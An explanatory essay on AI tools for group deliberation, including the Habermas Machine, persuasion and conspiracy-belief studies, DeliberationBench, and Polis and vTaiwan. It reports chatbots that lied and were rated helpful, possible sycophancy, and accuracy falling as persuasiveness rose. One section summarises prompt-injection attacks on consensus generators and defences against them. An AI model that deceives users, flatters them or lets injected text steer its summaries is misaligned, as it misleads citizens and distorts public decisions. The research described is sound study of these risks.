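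Participants' own opinions moved the other way. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, depending on the set of groups, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. The difference is not large, but if people had changed sides at random, majorities would have tended to shrink because they have more members to lose.

A minority could therefore see its position better represented in the statement and still lose supporters. This is not necessarily unfair, since good arguments may have changed people's minds. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority were not detectably more likely to move that way, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the drafts pushed them. But the weight of 0.36 is of limited help to someone who later has to find a mistake, because it measures where a text falls between agreeing and disagreeing, not which reasons the text contains.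 A revised statement could move closer to the drivers' position on the speed limit while leaving out their warning about the sign.

### A virtual assembly without witnesses

Most participants had signed up through a website that pays people to take part in research. To test the machine on a more representative group, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies. In spring 2023, 200 people chosen to resemble the British population met online for three weekly one-hour sessions. All groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction.

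They found some evidence of this on five of the nine.

| Position | Supported before | Supported after | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal |

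Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to universal free childcare rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in people's ratings was too small to distinguish from chance. The marginal results deserve caution because, if nine unrelated questions each have a 5 per cent chance of producing a false positive, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one will.

The asylum result is the most striking, because a minority position became a majority one after less than half an hour of work on the question. Participants heard no witnesses and received no briefing. The machine cannot check facts, as its designers acknowledge, so a misinformed group may end up with an inaccurate statement. In Ireland, by contrast, assembly members heard from 25 experts before they voted on abortion. An assembly that replaced expert hearings with an exchange of opinions would learn what its members already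 believed.

The researchers checked whether the machine had biased the results. Groups whose statements leaned further towards a position were not significantly more likely to move towards it. But because the check compares groups with one another, it would miss a bias that affected every group's statements equally. All the groups in the assembly used the machine, so the results cannot show how far opinions would have moved without it.

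### Help with thinking instead of drafting

An AI system can also prepare people for a discussion without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The topics were federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and police use of live facial recognition.

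Before the discussion, each member of a third of the groups spent seven minutes talking alone to a chatbot that asked questions and avoided taking sides. It prompted people to say what they thought, to separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and to imagine how an opponent might reason. Members of another third answered similar questions in writing without a chatbot, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed its topic by text message, with no AI present and no instruction to agree.

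The researchers scored every relevant message with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. Messages earn points for justifying a position, respecting other people's arguments and similar qualities. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video or written answers alone. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing answers alone had no detectable effect on the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than watching the video did.

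The improvement with the chatbot was larger in the 303 groups that included people on both sides, and there was no sign of improvement in the 88 like-minded groups. This fits the experiment on choosing a pilot, in which groups that began in agreement had little to discuss.

There are two reasons to be careful with the scores. Gemma 4, the AI model that had held the reflective conversations, also did the scoring, so it may have favoured the kind of reasoning it had just encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, and they report good agreement. The index also awards points for trying to build consensus, so a group can improve its score partly by becoming more conciliatory.

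Surprisingly, opinions converged even though the chatbot was not designed to produce agreement. During the discussion, the gap between a group's two most distant members narrowed in every condition, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the video, 0.45 after solitary writing and 0.56 after the chatbot. Each reduction was statistically significant, but the differences between them may not be. People's opinions moved by about the same amount overall in all three conditions, but those who had used the chatbot did more of their rethinking before they met the others. A group can evidently move closer together without anybody drafting a statement for it, so a council that wanted both good arguments and some agreement might not need a tool built to seek agreement.

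*Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, compares the two aims more directly, but with only 16 participants. They were master's students in the Netherlands, who discussed two climate policies in groups of four. Every two and a half minutes, an AI system interrupted with a message. In one session, it summarised the common ground and the remaining disagreements, then suggested a compromise. In the other, it compared the discussion with viewpoints from a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people, picked one that was missing and presented evidence for it.

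With the system that looked for common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they first leaned. One of them had started with three of its four members against the policy. With the system that added missing views, most groups became more moderate. The students said the missing views brought in more new arguments and made it easier to disagree with the dominant opinion, while the other system was better at finding common ground.

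Four groups are far too few to settle anything, and Xia and colleagues call their findings "descriptive rather than conclusive". Even a larger experiment with the same result would not show whether the groups' opinions had improved, because moving away from a first opinion is an improvement only if that opinion was wrong or poorly supported. The design is good at bringing in objections that nobody present would have raised. In the Welsh town, it might have produced the drivers' argument about the road sign even if no driver had come to the meeting.

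Neither of these experiments followed up with participants after the discussion, nor did the tests of the Habermas Machine. They cannot show whether opinions stayed closer together a month later, or whether people who had agreed on a statement would notice evidence against it.

### How long a change of mind lasts

Conversations between one person and one chatbot can provide evidence about durability. They are easier to follow up because researchers don't have to reassemble a group, but they differ from deliberation because nobody else is there to object.

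Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory with evidence suited to what each person had written. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to about 64 on a 100-point scale. In the first of their two experiments, the researchers followed up after ten days and after two months, and the effect was still there.

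A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of a set of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The participants therefore had good reason to change their minds, so this is an unusually clear case of a lasting and informed change.

In 2026 *Science*, the journal that published the study, issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the published analysis did not screen participants in the way the article described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The main finding still looks secure. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a reduction of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots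 help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

Changes in political opinion seem to fade faster. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They told language models to persuade people of positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If such a chatbot raised residents' support for the split limit by ten points in June, about four of those points would remain in July.

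The difference may arise because a conspiracy theory is a factual claim that evidence can refute, whereas a view on taxation also depends on a person's values. People who hear a good argument for a tax cut return to the same families, newspapers and interests. But the two studies used different models, participants and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

An effect can also grow after the conversation ends. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) held two sessions, 14 days apart, with 527 Americans. Some argued for their own side of a political issue while a chatbot defended the other, and others had to argue against their own side. Those who defended their own views became less hostile to their opponents straight away. Those who argued the opposing case showed less immediate benefit,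 but over the next two weeks they became a little better at seeing things from other people's point of view.

The researchers had not planned the analysis that revealed the delayed gain, and the comparison with people who wrote essays without AI depends on only ten of them. The result is a hint that a devil's advocate may benefit from the exercise later than the audience does. If the researchers had stopped after the first session, they would have concluded that arguing against oneself was the worse method.

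### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models' factual claims were accurate. They used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81 per cent were accurate, but several of the things that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

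Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most effective. It was 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. When told to provide facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the proportion that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Changes to the models themselves had mixed effects.

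| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Use the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choose each reply for its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Train the model to imitate persuasive conversations (open models) | No reliable change | +4.9 points |

The falsehoods do not appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, people respond to the quantity of evidence, and a model makes more mistakes when it has to produce a lot of it. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would produce about 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. That is about one claim every 25 seconds,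 too fast for anyone to check while also replying.

Nobody instructs an AI mediator to win an argument, but the method in the second row of the table closely resembles the Habermas Machine's. In both, a language model writes many possible texts and another model picks one by predicting how people will react. Hackenburg and colleagues selected for changes of mind, and accuracy fell slightly. Tessler and colleagues selected for endorsement, and their procedure did not select for truth. A group statement contains far fewer factual claims than a persuasive conversation, so the risk of inaccuracy is probably smaller. An organiser could reduce it further by having people check the factual claims in the leading candidate statements before anyone votes.

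Users' ratings would be a poor substitute for such a check. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. The people it misled rated it as more informative and collaborative than the others did, and came away trusting AI more.

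In the same experiments, instructing the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened their ability to promote conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. People misled by an AI believed the theories less after the researchers told them the truth. In a town where everybody has signed the same statement, finding somebody with a reason to correct a mistake may be harder than persuading people to accept the correction.

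### When AI moves people in the same direction as a deliberative poll

These chatbots were meant to persuade, but most people who discuss politics with a chatbot just want to talk about an issue, and may change their minds as they do. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose a way to judge whether that influence is healthy without first deciding who is right about the issue, by checking whether a chatbot moves people's opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does.

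The researchers took 65 proposals from four earlier American polls, including America in One Room and its follow-up on climate and energy. They assigned 4,088 people to discuss a group of these proposals with one of six language models, or to talk to the model about travel. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, which lasted about ten minutes. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in rating with the change in the original poll.

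Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations, both on American policy and on how chatbots should behave. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so it came from discussing the issue and not merely from using a chatbot or answering the questions twice. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

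The chatbots moved people in the same direction as a balanced discussion did, which is somewhat reassuring because consistent movement the opposite way would need explaining. But this match does not show that people were well informed.

The most basic problem with the benchmark is that the same change of opinion can have good or bad causes. Suppose support for the split limit rises by one point at a deliberative weekend because residents see the town's injury figures, and by the same amount among chatbot users because the chatbot doubles the true figure. The benchmark would record a perfect match. Its designers, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. The experiment asked participants how accurate the chatbot seemed,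 but their answers may not reveal deception, since people in the conspiracy experiments thought well of a chatbot that had lied to them.

Averages can also match when the changes behind them are quite different. Suppose equal numbers of drivers and parents rate the 20mph limit out of 10.

| | Drivers | Parents | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| After a deliberative weekend | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
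| After talking to a chatbot | 2 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The average rises by one point in both cases. At the weekend, each side moves towards the other. With the chatbot, the drivers keep their view and the parents become more certain of theirs.

The real results were less extreme but differed in the same way. In the original polls on American policy, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on average, but after the conversations with AI it did not narrow at all. Opinions overall became less spread out in the polls and slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though this increase was not clearly larger than among people who had talked about travel. The match in direction still held within each party and among people who started on the same side, so the conversations were not just pushing everyone further towards their own camp. Hewitt and colleagues suspect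 that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to do, but they did not test this explanation.

The polls are an imperfect standard. A chatbot would score well if it shared a slant in a poll's briefing, and badly if it supplied a decisive fact that the briefing left out. The benchmark's designers therefore do not want developers to train models to match the polls, and they recommend also testing whether people end up believing true things.

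Adding a knowledge test, as several earlier deliberative polls did, would show whether the people who changed their minds after talking to a chatbot were the ones who had learned something.

The benchmark also uses the opinions people reported at the end of each poll. Nine of the 65 proposals, on taxes and benefits, come from the 2019 weekend in Dallas. Within ten months, the participants had gone most of the way back to their earlier opinions on the economy. A chatbot that reproduced the Dallas results exactly might therefore lead people to conclusions that the Dallas participants did not keep.

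## Tests of how AI-built agreement can be manipulated

The volunteers who tested the Habermas Machine had little reason to cheat, because no council was going to act on their statements. In a real dispute over a speed limit, a bus company might badly want the 30mph limit back, and a council officer might prefer whichever limit needs no new signs.

AI mediation makes it harder to manipulate a decision by controlling the options. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) notes that people who write their own opinions need not choose from a list that the organisers drew up. The officer could no longer keep the split limit off the agenda if a resident proposed it. But a language model drafts the texts that residents vote on, and outsiders cannot easily see why its drafts give some opinions more weight than others. Some of the officer's power passes to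 whoever builds or configures the program, and participants gain new ways to interfere.

### Who takes part

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists ways to rig an AI system that takes its values from a population. Designers have to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the public, because they can't establish what the public wants until they have made them. Baum doesn't measure how often such manipulation occurs. The paper is mainly about the values that guide AI systems themselves, but the town faces the same three decisions.

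If the officer invites only people who live on the main road, the statement will probably favour 20mph, whereas inviting everyone who drives along it would favour 30mph. The officer could defend either list, so a biased choice would be hard to prove. Drawing lots stops the officer from picking individuals, but somebody still has to decide whose names go into the draw. An open website avoids that decision but may let one person sign up several times.

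Baum counts any action, even honest teaching, as manipulation if it shifts the overall result in the actor's favour. Designers therefore need a separate standard for which kinds of influence are acceptable, and they cannot get it by adding up people's values.

### What participants write

People can exaggerate their views, like the resident who claimed to want a 50mph limit. They can also submit text that a language model may treat as an instruction instead of an opinion, which security researchers call prompt injection. A human mediator who read such text would probably ignore it or complain.

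Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, tested such attacks on opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. They took groups of opinions on 62 policy questions and replaced one opinion in each group with a manipulative text. Language models then wrote consensus statements from the original and altered groups, and a classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the original statement matched the group's majority, which left 35,521. They counted an attack as successful if the label changed.

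With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the success rate was between 26 and 39 per cent on most groups of topics. The rate varied more by political position. The researchers matched the questions with British parties' 2024 manifestos to see who would benefit from a shift. The rate was between 41 and nearly 80 per cent for shifts that would benefit Reform UK, the Conservatives and the Ulster unionist parties, and generally below 27 per cent for the other parties. Two other small models showed a similar imbalance. One possible explanation is that the original statements seldom took the positions of the parties with higher rates, which left more room for a shift.

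These figures overstate the danger in some respects. They include shifts in directions the attacker did not want. Replacing one opinion in five can also change a result without manipulation. For example, if a group divides three to two and an honest opponent replaces one of the three, the majority changes sides. Nobody voted on the statements, either, whereas in the full Habermas Machine procedure the other four residents could reject a statement that ignored them.

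The attacks were most effective when a group was evenly divided. This gives some support to the claim that agreement protects a decision from manipulation, but the reason may simply be that one altered opinion matters less in a group of five who all agree. In a further test with statements by Swiss election candidates, a single attack sometimes worked even when the model had more than 30 contributions to summarise.

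Gudiño and colleagues also tested a three-stage defence. First, a separate program deleted 99.3 per cent of manipulative texts and no honest opinions. Other models then reduced each remaining opinion to a label and a list of reasons. Finally, the researchers trained the statement-writing model to follow the majority. Among statements that clearly agreed or disagreed, the first two stages cut the success rate of attacks to between 1.8 and 11.8 per cent, and the third cut it to between 0 and 1.9 per cent. Without an attack, the defence changed only 1.2 to 3.7 per cent of results.

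That is a large improvement, but it comes partly from giving the model an easier task. A system trained to report the majority view is hard to manipulate but less useful as a mediator, because a group of five split three to two may get a statement that favours the three. The rates were much higher when the researchers included ambiguous statements, which a closely divided group might honestly produce. Reducing opinions to lists of reasons could also remove the drivers' warning about the road sign. The researchers warn that attackers who know about a filter may write text that gets past it.

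They suggest limiting the damage by having small groups write separate statements, which are then combined. An attack would affect only one group at first, but whoever assigned people to groups would gain power. Suppose 25 residents sit at five tables of five, and nine of them want 30mph throughout. If an officer seats three of the nine at each of three tables, they have a majority at those three tables. If each table's statement follows its majority, and the final statement follows most of the tables, the nine get their way with 36 per cent of the residents. Baum lists gerrymandering, the electoral version of this, among the ways to manipulate a system's design. Drawing lots for seats would stop anyone from deliberately arranging the tables this way.

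### What the model drafts and what it leaves out

A model can produce an unfair set of drafts even when nobody is attacking it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Habermas Machine runs four simulated elections, each among 16 drafts, and that participants rank only the four winners. The machine therefore discards 60 of the 64 drafts before any participant reads them. If none of the 64 mentions the road sign, no voting rule can select a draft that does.

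*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* proposes a remedy at the drafting stage. Its search method builds a statement piece by piece, choosing wording to suit whichever participant agrees with it least. In tests, the worst-served participants fared better than under methods without this kind of search. But a participant who agrees with nothing could have a great deal of influence over such a system, which gives people a reason to exaggerate their disagreement.

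*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries by 18 language models systematically under-represented minority positions. The researchers first collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote down their own views and rated how well a summary represented them. The researchers used these ratings to train an automatic judge, which then scored the 18 models' summaries. The order of the opinions also affected the summaries, so someone running a consultation might be able to influence its summary just by rearranging the responses.

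The comparison of the 18 models depends on the accuracy of the automatic judge. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. When it ranked the five original models by how well their summaries represented individuals, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.60, lower than for any other quality it judged. General-purpose language models were even less accurate judges, with correlations no higher than 0.4. A council should therefore not rely on one AI system to confirm that another has included everybody.

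The Habermas Machine treated minorities better on average, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee better treatment for the minority in any particular group.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) proposes publishing a selection of participants' own comments instead of a summary. A rule called justified representation can then prevent some omissions. Suppose the council will publish five of the comments that twenty residents have submitted. If any four residents, a fifth of the group, all approve of the same comment, the published list must include something that at least one of them approves of. The rule would apply, for example, to four drivers who all approved of a comment about their worry over the sign.

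*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) tested this rule on comments about campus protests from Remesh, an online discussion platform. The rule significantly improved representation without making the selected comments worse on other measures of conversational quality. It protects real minorities from neglect, but it would also reserve a place among the selected comments for one person with four false accounts.

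### How a different counting rule changes the winner

Suppose five residents have written their opinions and the program has drafted three statements. Statement A supports 20mph throughout, B supports the split limit, and C supports 30mph throughout. The program predicts that the three residents who are parents would rank them A, B, C, and that the two who use the bus would rank them B, C, A.

Statement A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would therefore choose A, even though two of the five voters rank it last.

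The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains that the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda wanted the winner to reflect all of a voter's comparisons between options. With three options, a Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three of the five residents rank A first and B second, and the other two rank B first and C second. A therefore gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2. B wins, although three of the five residents prefer A.

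A prediction error could have the same effect as a change of rule. If the program wrongly predicted that one parent preferred B to A, B would win under either method. A program that often wrongly predicts the rankings of people who write very little, or in Welsh, would give those people less influence even though it counted everyone's predicted ranking equally.

The residents would see only the winning text and might assume that the program had found what they had in common. The philosopher Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a similar concern about the Habermas Machine in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants' trust may come from seeing the system as objective and misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method and how developers tuned the model. They call for research into how such perceptions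 affect the outcome. To test this, researchers could tell some groups that a different rule would have chosen another statement, show them both statements, and see whether they still endorsed the first.

Exaggeration also works better under some rules than others. Under the Borda count, two of the parents could pretend to like B least. A would then have 6 points, B 5 and C 4, so the parents would get their first choice. They could do this without filling in a false ballot, by writing paragraphs that attacked the split limit more fiercely than 30mph throughout, so that the program inferred the wrong ranking. A similar tactic could work against the system in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which chooses the statement with the highest average rating. In that paper, AI agents represented lawmakers and took their positions from recorded votes, so they could not exaggerate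 as residents might.

Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method is unsuitable for finding common ground because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. They prefer a rule that gives groups a veto in proportion to their size. A group that makes up 40 per cent of participants can block a statement if all its members rank more than 60 per cent of the possible statements above it. In the example, the two bus users make up 40 per cent of participants and rank two of the three statements above A, so they can block it. The parents make up 60 per cent, so they would need to rank more than 40 per cent of the statements above B to block it, but they prefer only one of the three. Everyone prefers B to C, so C is also blocked and only B remains.

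This protection depends on which statements the model drafts. Suppose it adds A2, a near-copy of A that everyone ranks just below A. The parents now prefer two of the four statements to B, which is enough to block B. The bus users also prefer two of the four to A, but that is no longer enough to block A.

| Rule | Winner from A, B and C | Winner when the model adds A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze method | A | A |
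| Borda count | B, by 7 points to 6 | A, by 11 points to 9 |
| Proportional veto | B | A |

Only the Schulze method's result is unaffected by the copy. Schulze demonstrated this property in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018). Chooi and colleagues see a danger in this property. In their example, a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it, however many neutral drafts there are. With a proportional veto, even a small minority could block the insult. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that participants must regard the source of the drafts as fair, since the mix of drafts determines how much each group can veto.

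One test of this idea used preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. A procedure in which randomly chosen voters take turns striking out their least favourite statement reliably found one that no group had much reason to block. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that did much worse by this standard. Language models that wrote a compromise directly did well, except when they were poorly tuned to the population. The veto procedure is still not immune to false reports. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out complete protection for the usual kinds of voting rule. Moulin's median rule does offer that protection, but only when the options lie on a line, which freely written texts seldom do.

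Honesty about facts may be easier to reward. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes a system that scores sources and leaves out those below a threshold. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a source does best by reporting truthfully. The council could use something similar for claims about bus delays. It would work poorly for opinions, because nobody can verify a parent's wish for a slower road.

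### Who words the question

Baum's catalogue includes loaded questions. The officer could ask, "How much longer should bus passengers wait so that traffic can crawl at 20mph?" or "How many injuries should the town accept to save three minutes?" Even if residents answered honestly and the program summarised their answers perfectly, the result would still lean towards the officer's view.

As AI mediators get better at summarising answers, people become less likely to look for a problem in the question. The council could test whether the wording affects the result by giving each wording to a random half of the residents and comparing the statements. If the statements recommended different limits, neither would be a safe basis for a decision. The residents could also propose and vote on the wording, but the organiser would first have to ask them for proposals, and the phrasing of that request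 could influence them too.

### When AI delegates deliberate

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where people can take part in deliberations through an AI agent. The agent interviews the user, keeps notes on their views and can then join discussions without asking. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The site uses the Schulze method to select the winning statement. At the time of the paper, it had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

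The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Opinions that agents wrote on their own initiative had an average similarity in meaning of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar, and agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive ones.

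Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the people who did one may already have held more unusual views. Similar opinions may also be accurate. But if the agents are partly repeating what language models tend to say about a topic, the site will count one source many times. A developer who altered a widely used model could then shift dozens of apparently independent opinions without any user writing anything dishonest.

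Users of the site can change their notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the program then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows them something their agent has recently done. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose opinions came from the site's own agents had ever revised one. Correcting an agent's notes changed its future contributions but not its past ones, so a driver whose agent had misrepresented them in ten discussions would still have to find all ten errors.

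Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Replacing the Schulze method with another way of combining the same rankings made little difference to the scores, so the choice of method matters less in some groups than it did in the five-person example. The model's instructions mattered more. Asking for a specific proposal produced statements that a policymaker could act on, but the two AI judges disagreed about whether those statements represented people. One judge chose the specific statement over an ordinary summary in 26 per cent of clear verdicts, the other in 87 per cent.

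### Comparison with human facilitators

Human facilitators can steer a group too. In Snohomish County they kept bringing members back to the official question, and in Ireland the chair's legal advice may have decided a ballot. Gudiño and colleagues did not give their altered submissions to human mediators, so their results cannot show whether AI or human mediators are easier to manipulate.

A biased human facilitator usually affects one group, whose members can object, but residents who see only a program's finished statement have nothing to compare it with. However, if the organisers have kept the submissions, drafts, predicted rankings and settings, investigators can rerun the program with one participant removed, which they cannot do with a meeting led by a facilitator.

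For the town, an independent reviewer could rerun the program several times, leaving out a different resident's paragraph each time. The reviewer could also reorder the letters and count the predicted rankings under a second rule, and residents could check the rankings the program predicted for them. If the recommended speed limit changed easily, the council would know that the statement depended more on the procedure than on the residents' agreement. A stable result would be more reassuring, though it could still come from a slanted question or a bias that affected every run.

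## AI tools in public use: one agreed statement or a record of disagreement

Consultation tools differ in how much of participants' writing they keep and in what they give a council at the end. The Habermas Machine produces one text. Other tools produce a short list of texts or a map of who agrees with whom, and a few don't try to resolve the disagreement.

### How Polis maps opinions

Polis is a free, open-source website for large consultations. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it works. An organiser describes a topic, and participants write short statements about it. Other participants see these one at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Nobody can reply, so anyone who objects has to write a new statement for others to vote on. The program codes the votes as 1, −1 and 0. It then uses standard statistics, not a language model, to place people who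 vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divide them into two to five groups.

For each statement, Polis estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplies the estimates together. The estimate for one group is

(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

Suppose twenty residents vote on four statements, and the program finds a group of twelve who mostly favour 20mph and a group of eight who mostly favour 30mph.

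| Statement | Agree in 20mph group (of 12) | Agree in 30mph group (of 8) | Agree overall | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses should run on time | 10 | 7 | 85% | 0.63 |
| Keep 20mph near the school | 11 | 5 | 80% | 0.51 |
| Keep 20mph on the whole road | 12 | 1 | 65% | 0.19 |
| Drivers will miss a sign where the limit changes | 2 | 7 | 45% | 0.17 |

Almost two thirds of the residents want 20mph on the whole road, but that statement scores badly because the smaller group rejects it. The designers intended this. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, describes the score as a counter to "tyranny of the majority". But the same multiplication also puts the drivers' warning about the sign last.

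Multiplying the groups' approval rates can also favour a statement that most of the larger group rejects. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statement that 60 people support across two groups, one of 70 people and one of 30. If 60 per cent of each group support it, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If all 30 people in the small group support it but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, the product rises to 0.43. Remesh, which the United Nations has used in Libya, scores a statement by its approval rate in the least favourable group, so the statement would score higher with even support.

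Blair and colleagues mainly criticise both platforms for relying on a single division into groups. Suppose five of the twenty residents live in outlying villages, three of them in the 20mph group and two in the 30mph group. All five oppose moving the bus stop into the town centre, and everyone else supports it. The proposal wins 9 votes out of 12 in one group and 6 out of 8 in the other, and scores 0.50, about the same as keeping 20mph near the school. The score doesn't show that every villager opposes it. Blair and colleagues would instead divide people by how they voted on each of the other statements in turn, and average the results. In tests on real votes, their measures were also less sensitive than Polis's to missing votes, which are common because most participants see only some of the statements.

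### From a map to rules for Uber

Polis is best known for its role in Taiwan. In 2014 student protesters occupied government buildings over a trade deal with China, and the government then invited activists to build a better way to consult the public. g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, created vTaiwan, which combines Polis with other online tools and face-to-face meetings. Its first test, in August 2015, was on how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*.

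MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that within a few days, the map showed one group in favour of Uber and another, about twice as large, against it. Participants then began to write statements that might win votes from both sides, on issues such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven won almost universal approval, including one that "private passenger vehicles should be registered" and another that drivers should be free to join several fleets and platforms. Audrey Tang, who later became digital minister, took the seven statements into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted regulations along similar lines.

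The dispute continued, and Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after mounting fines. It returned two months later, as Toh (2017) reported in *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*, now working through car rental firms under a deal with the transport ministry. AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020) recounts how that deal collapsed. Taxi companies complained that Uber was running a taxi service in disguise and undercutting their fares. In 2019, with a close presidential election approaching, the ministry introduced an "Uber clause" that allowed rental firms to charge only by the hour or day. By the end of the year Uber had little choice but to join a government taxi programme, and its fares became almost identical to those of ordinary taxis.

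The agreed statements that MIT Technology Review quotes could fit either arrangement. People agreed that the rules should be fair, that vehicles should be registered and that drivers may use several platforms, but the statements leave open whether Uber may charge less than a taxi, the question that mattered most to the taxi companies. The rules were also easy to reverse, but that doesn't ensure that a reversal corrects a mistake. AmCham Taiwan attributes the reversal to the taxi industry's political influence, not to any evidence that passengers had suffered. AmCham represents businesses and regrets the outcome, so it is not a neutral source.

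### What became of vTaiwan

By August 2018 vTaiwan's website listed 26 cases and claimed that 80 per cent had led to "decisive government action", a phrase that leaves open how long the action lasted. In one case, about 450 people helped to break a deadlock over online alcohol sales in the spring of 2016, and the government put their suggestions into a bill within weeks. A new administration then withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law.

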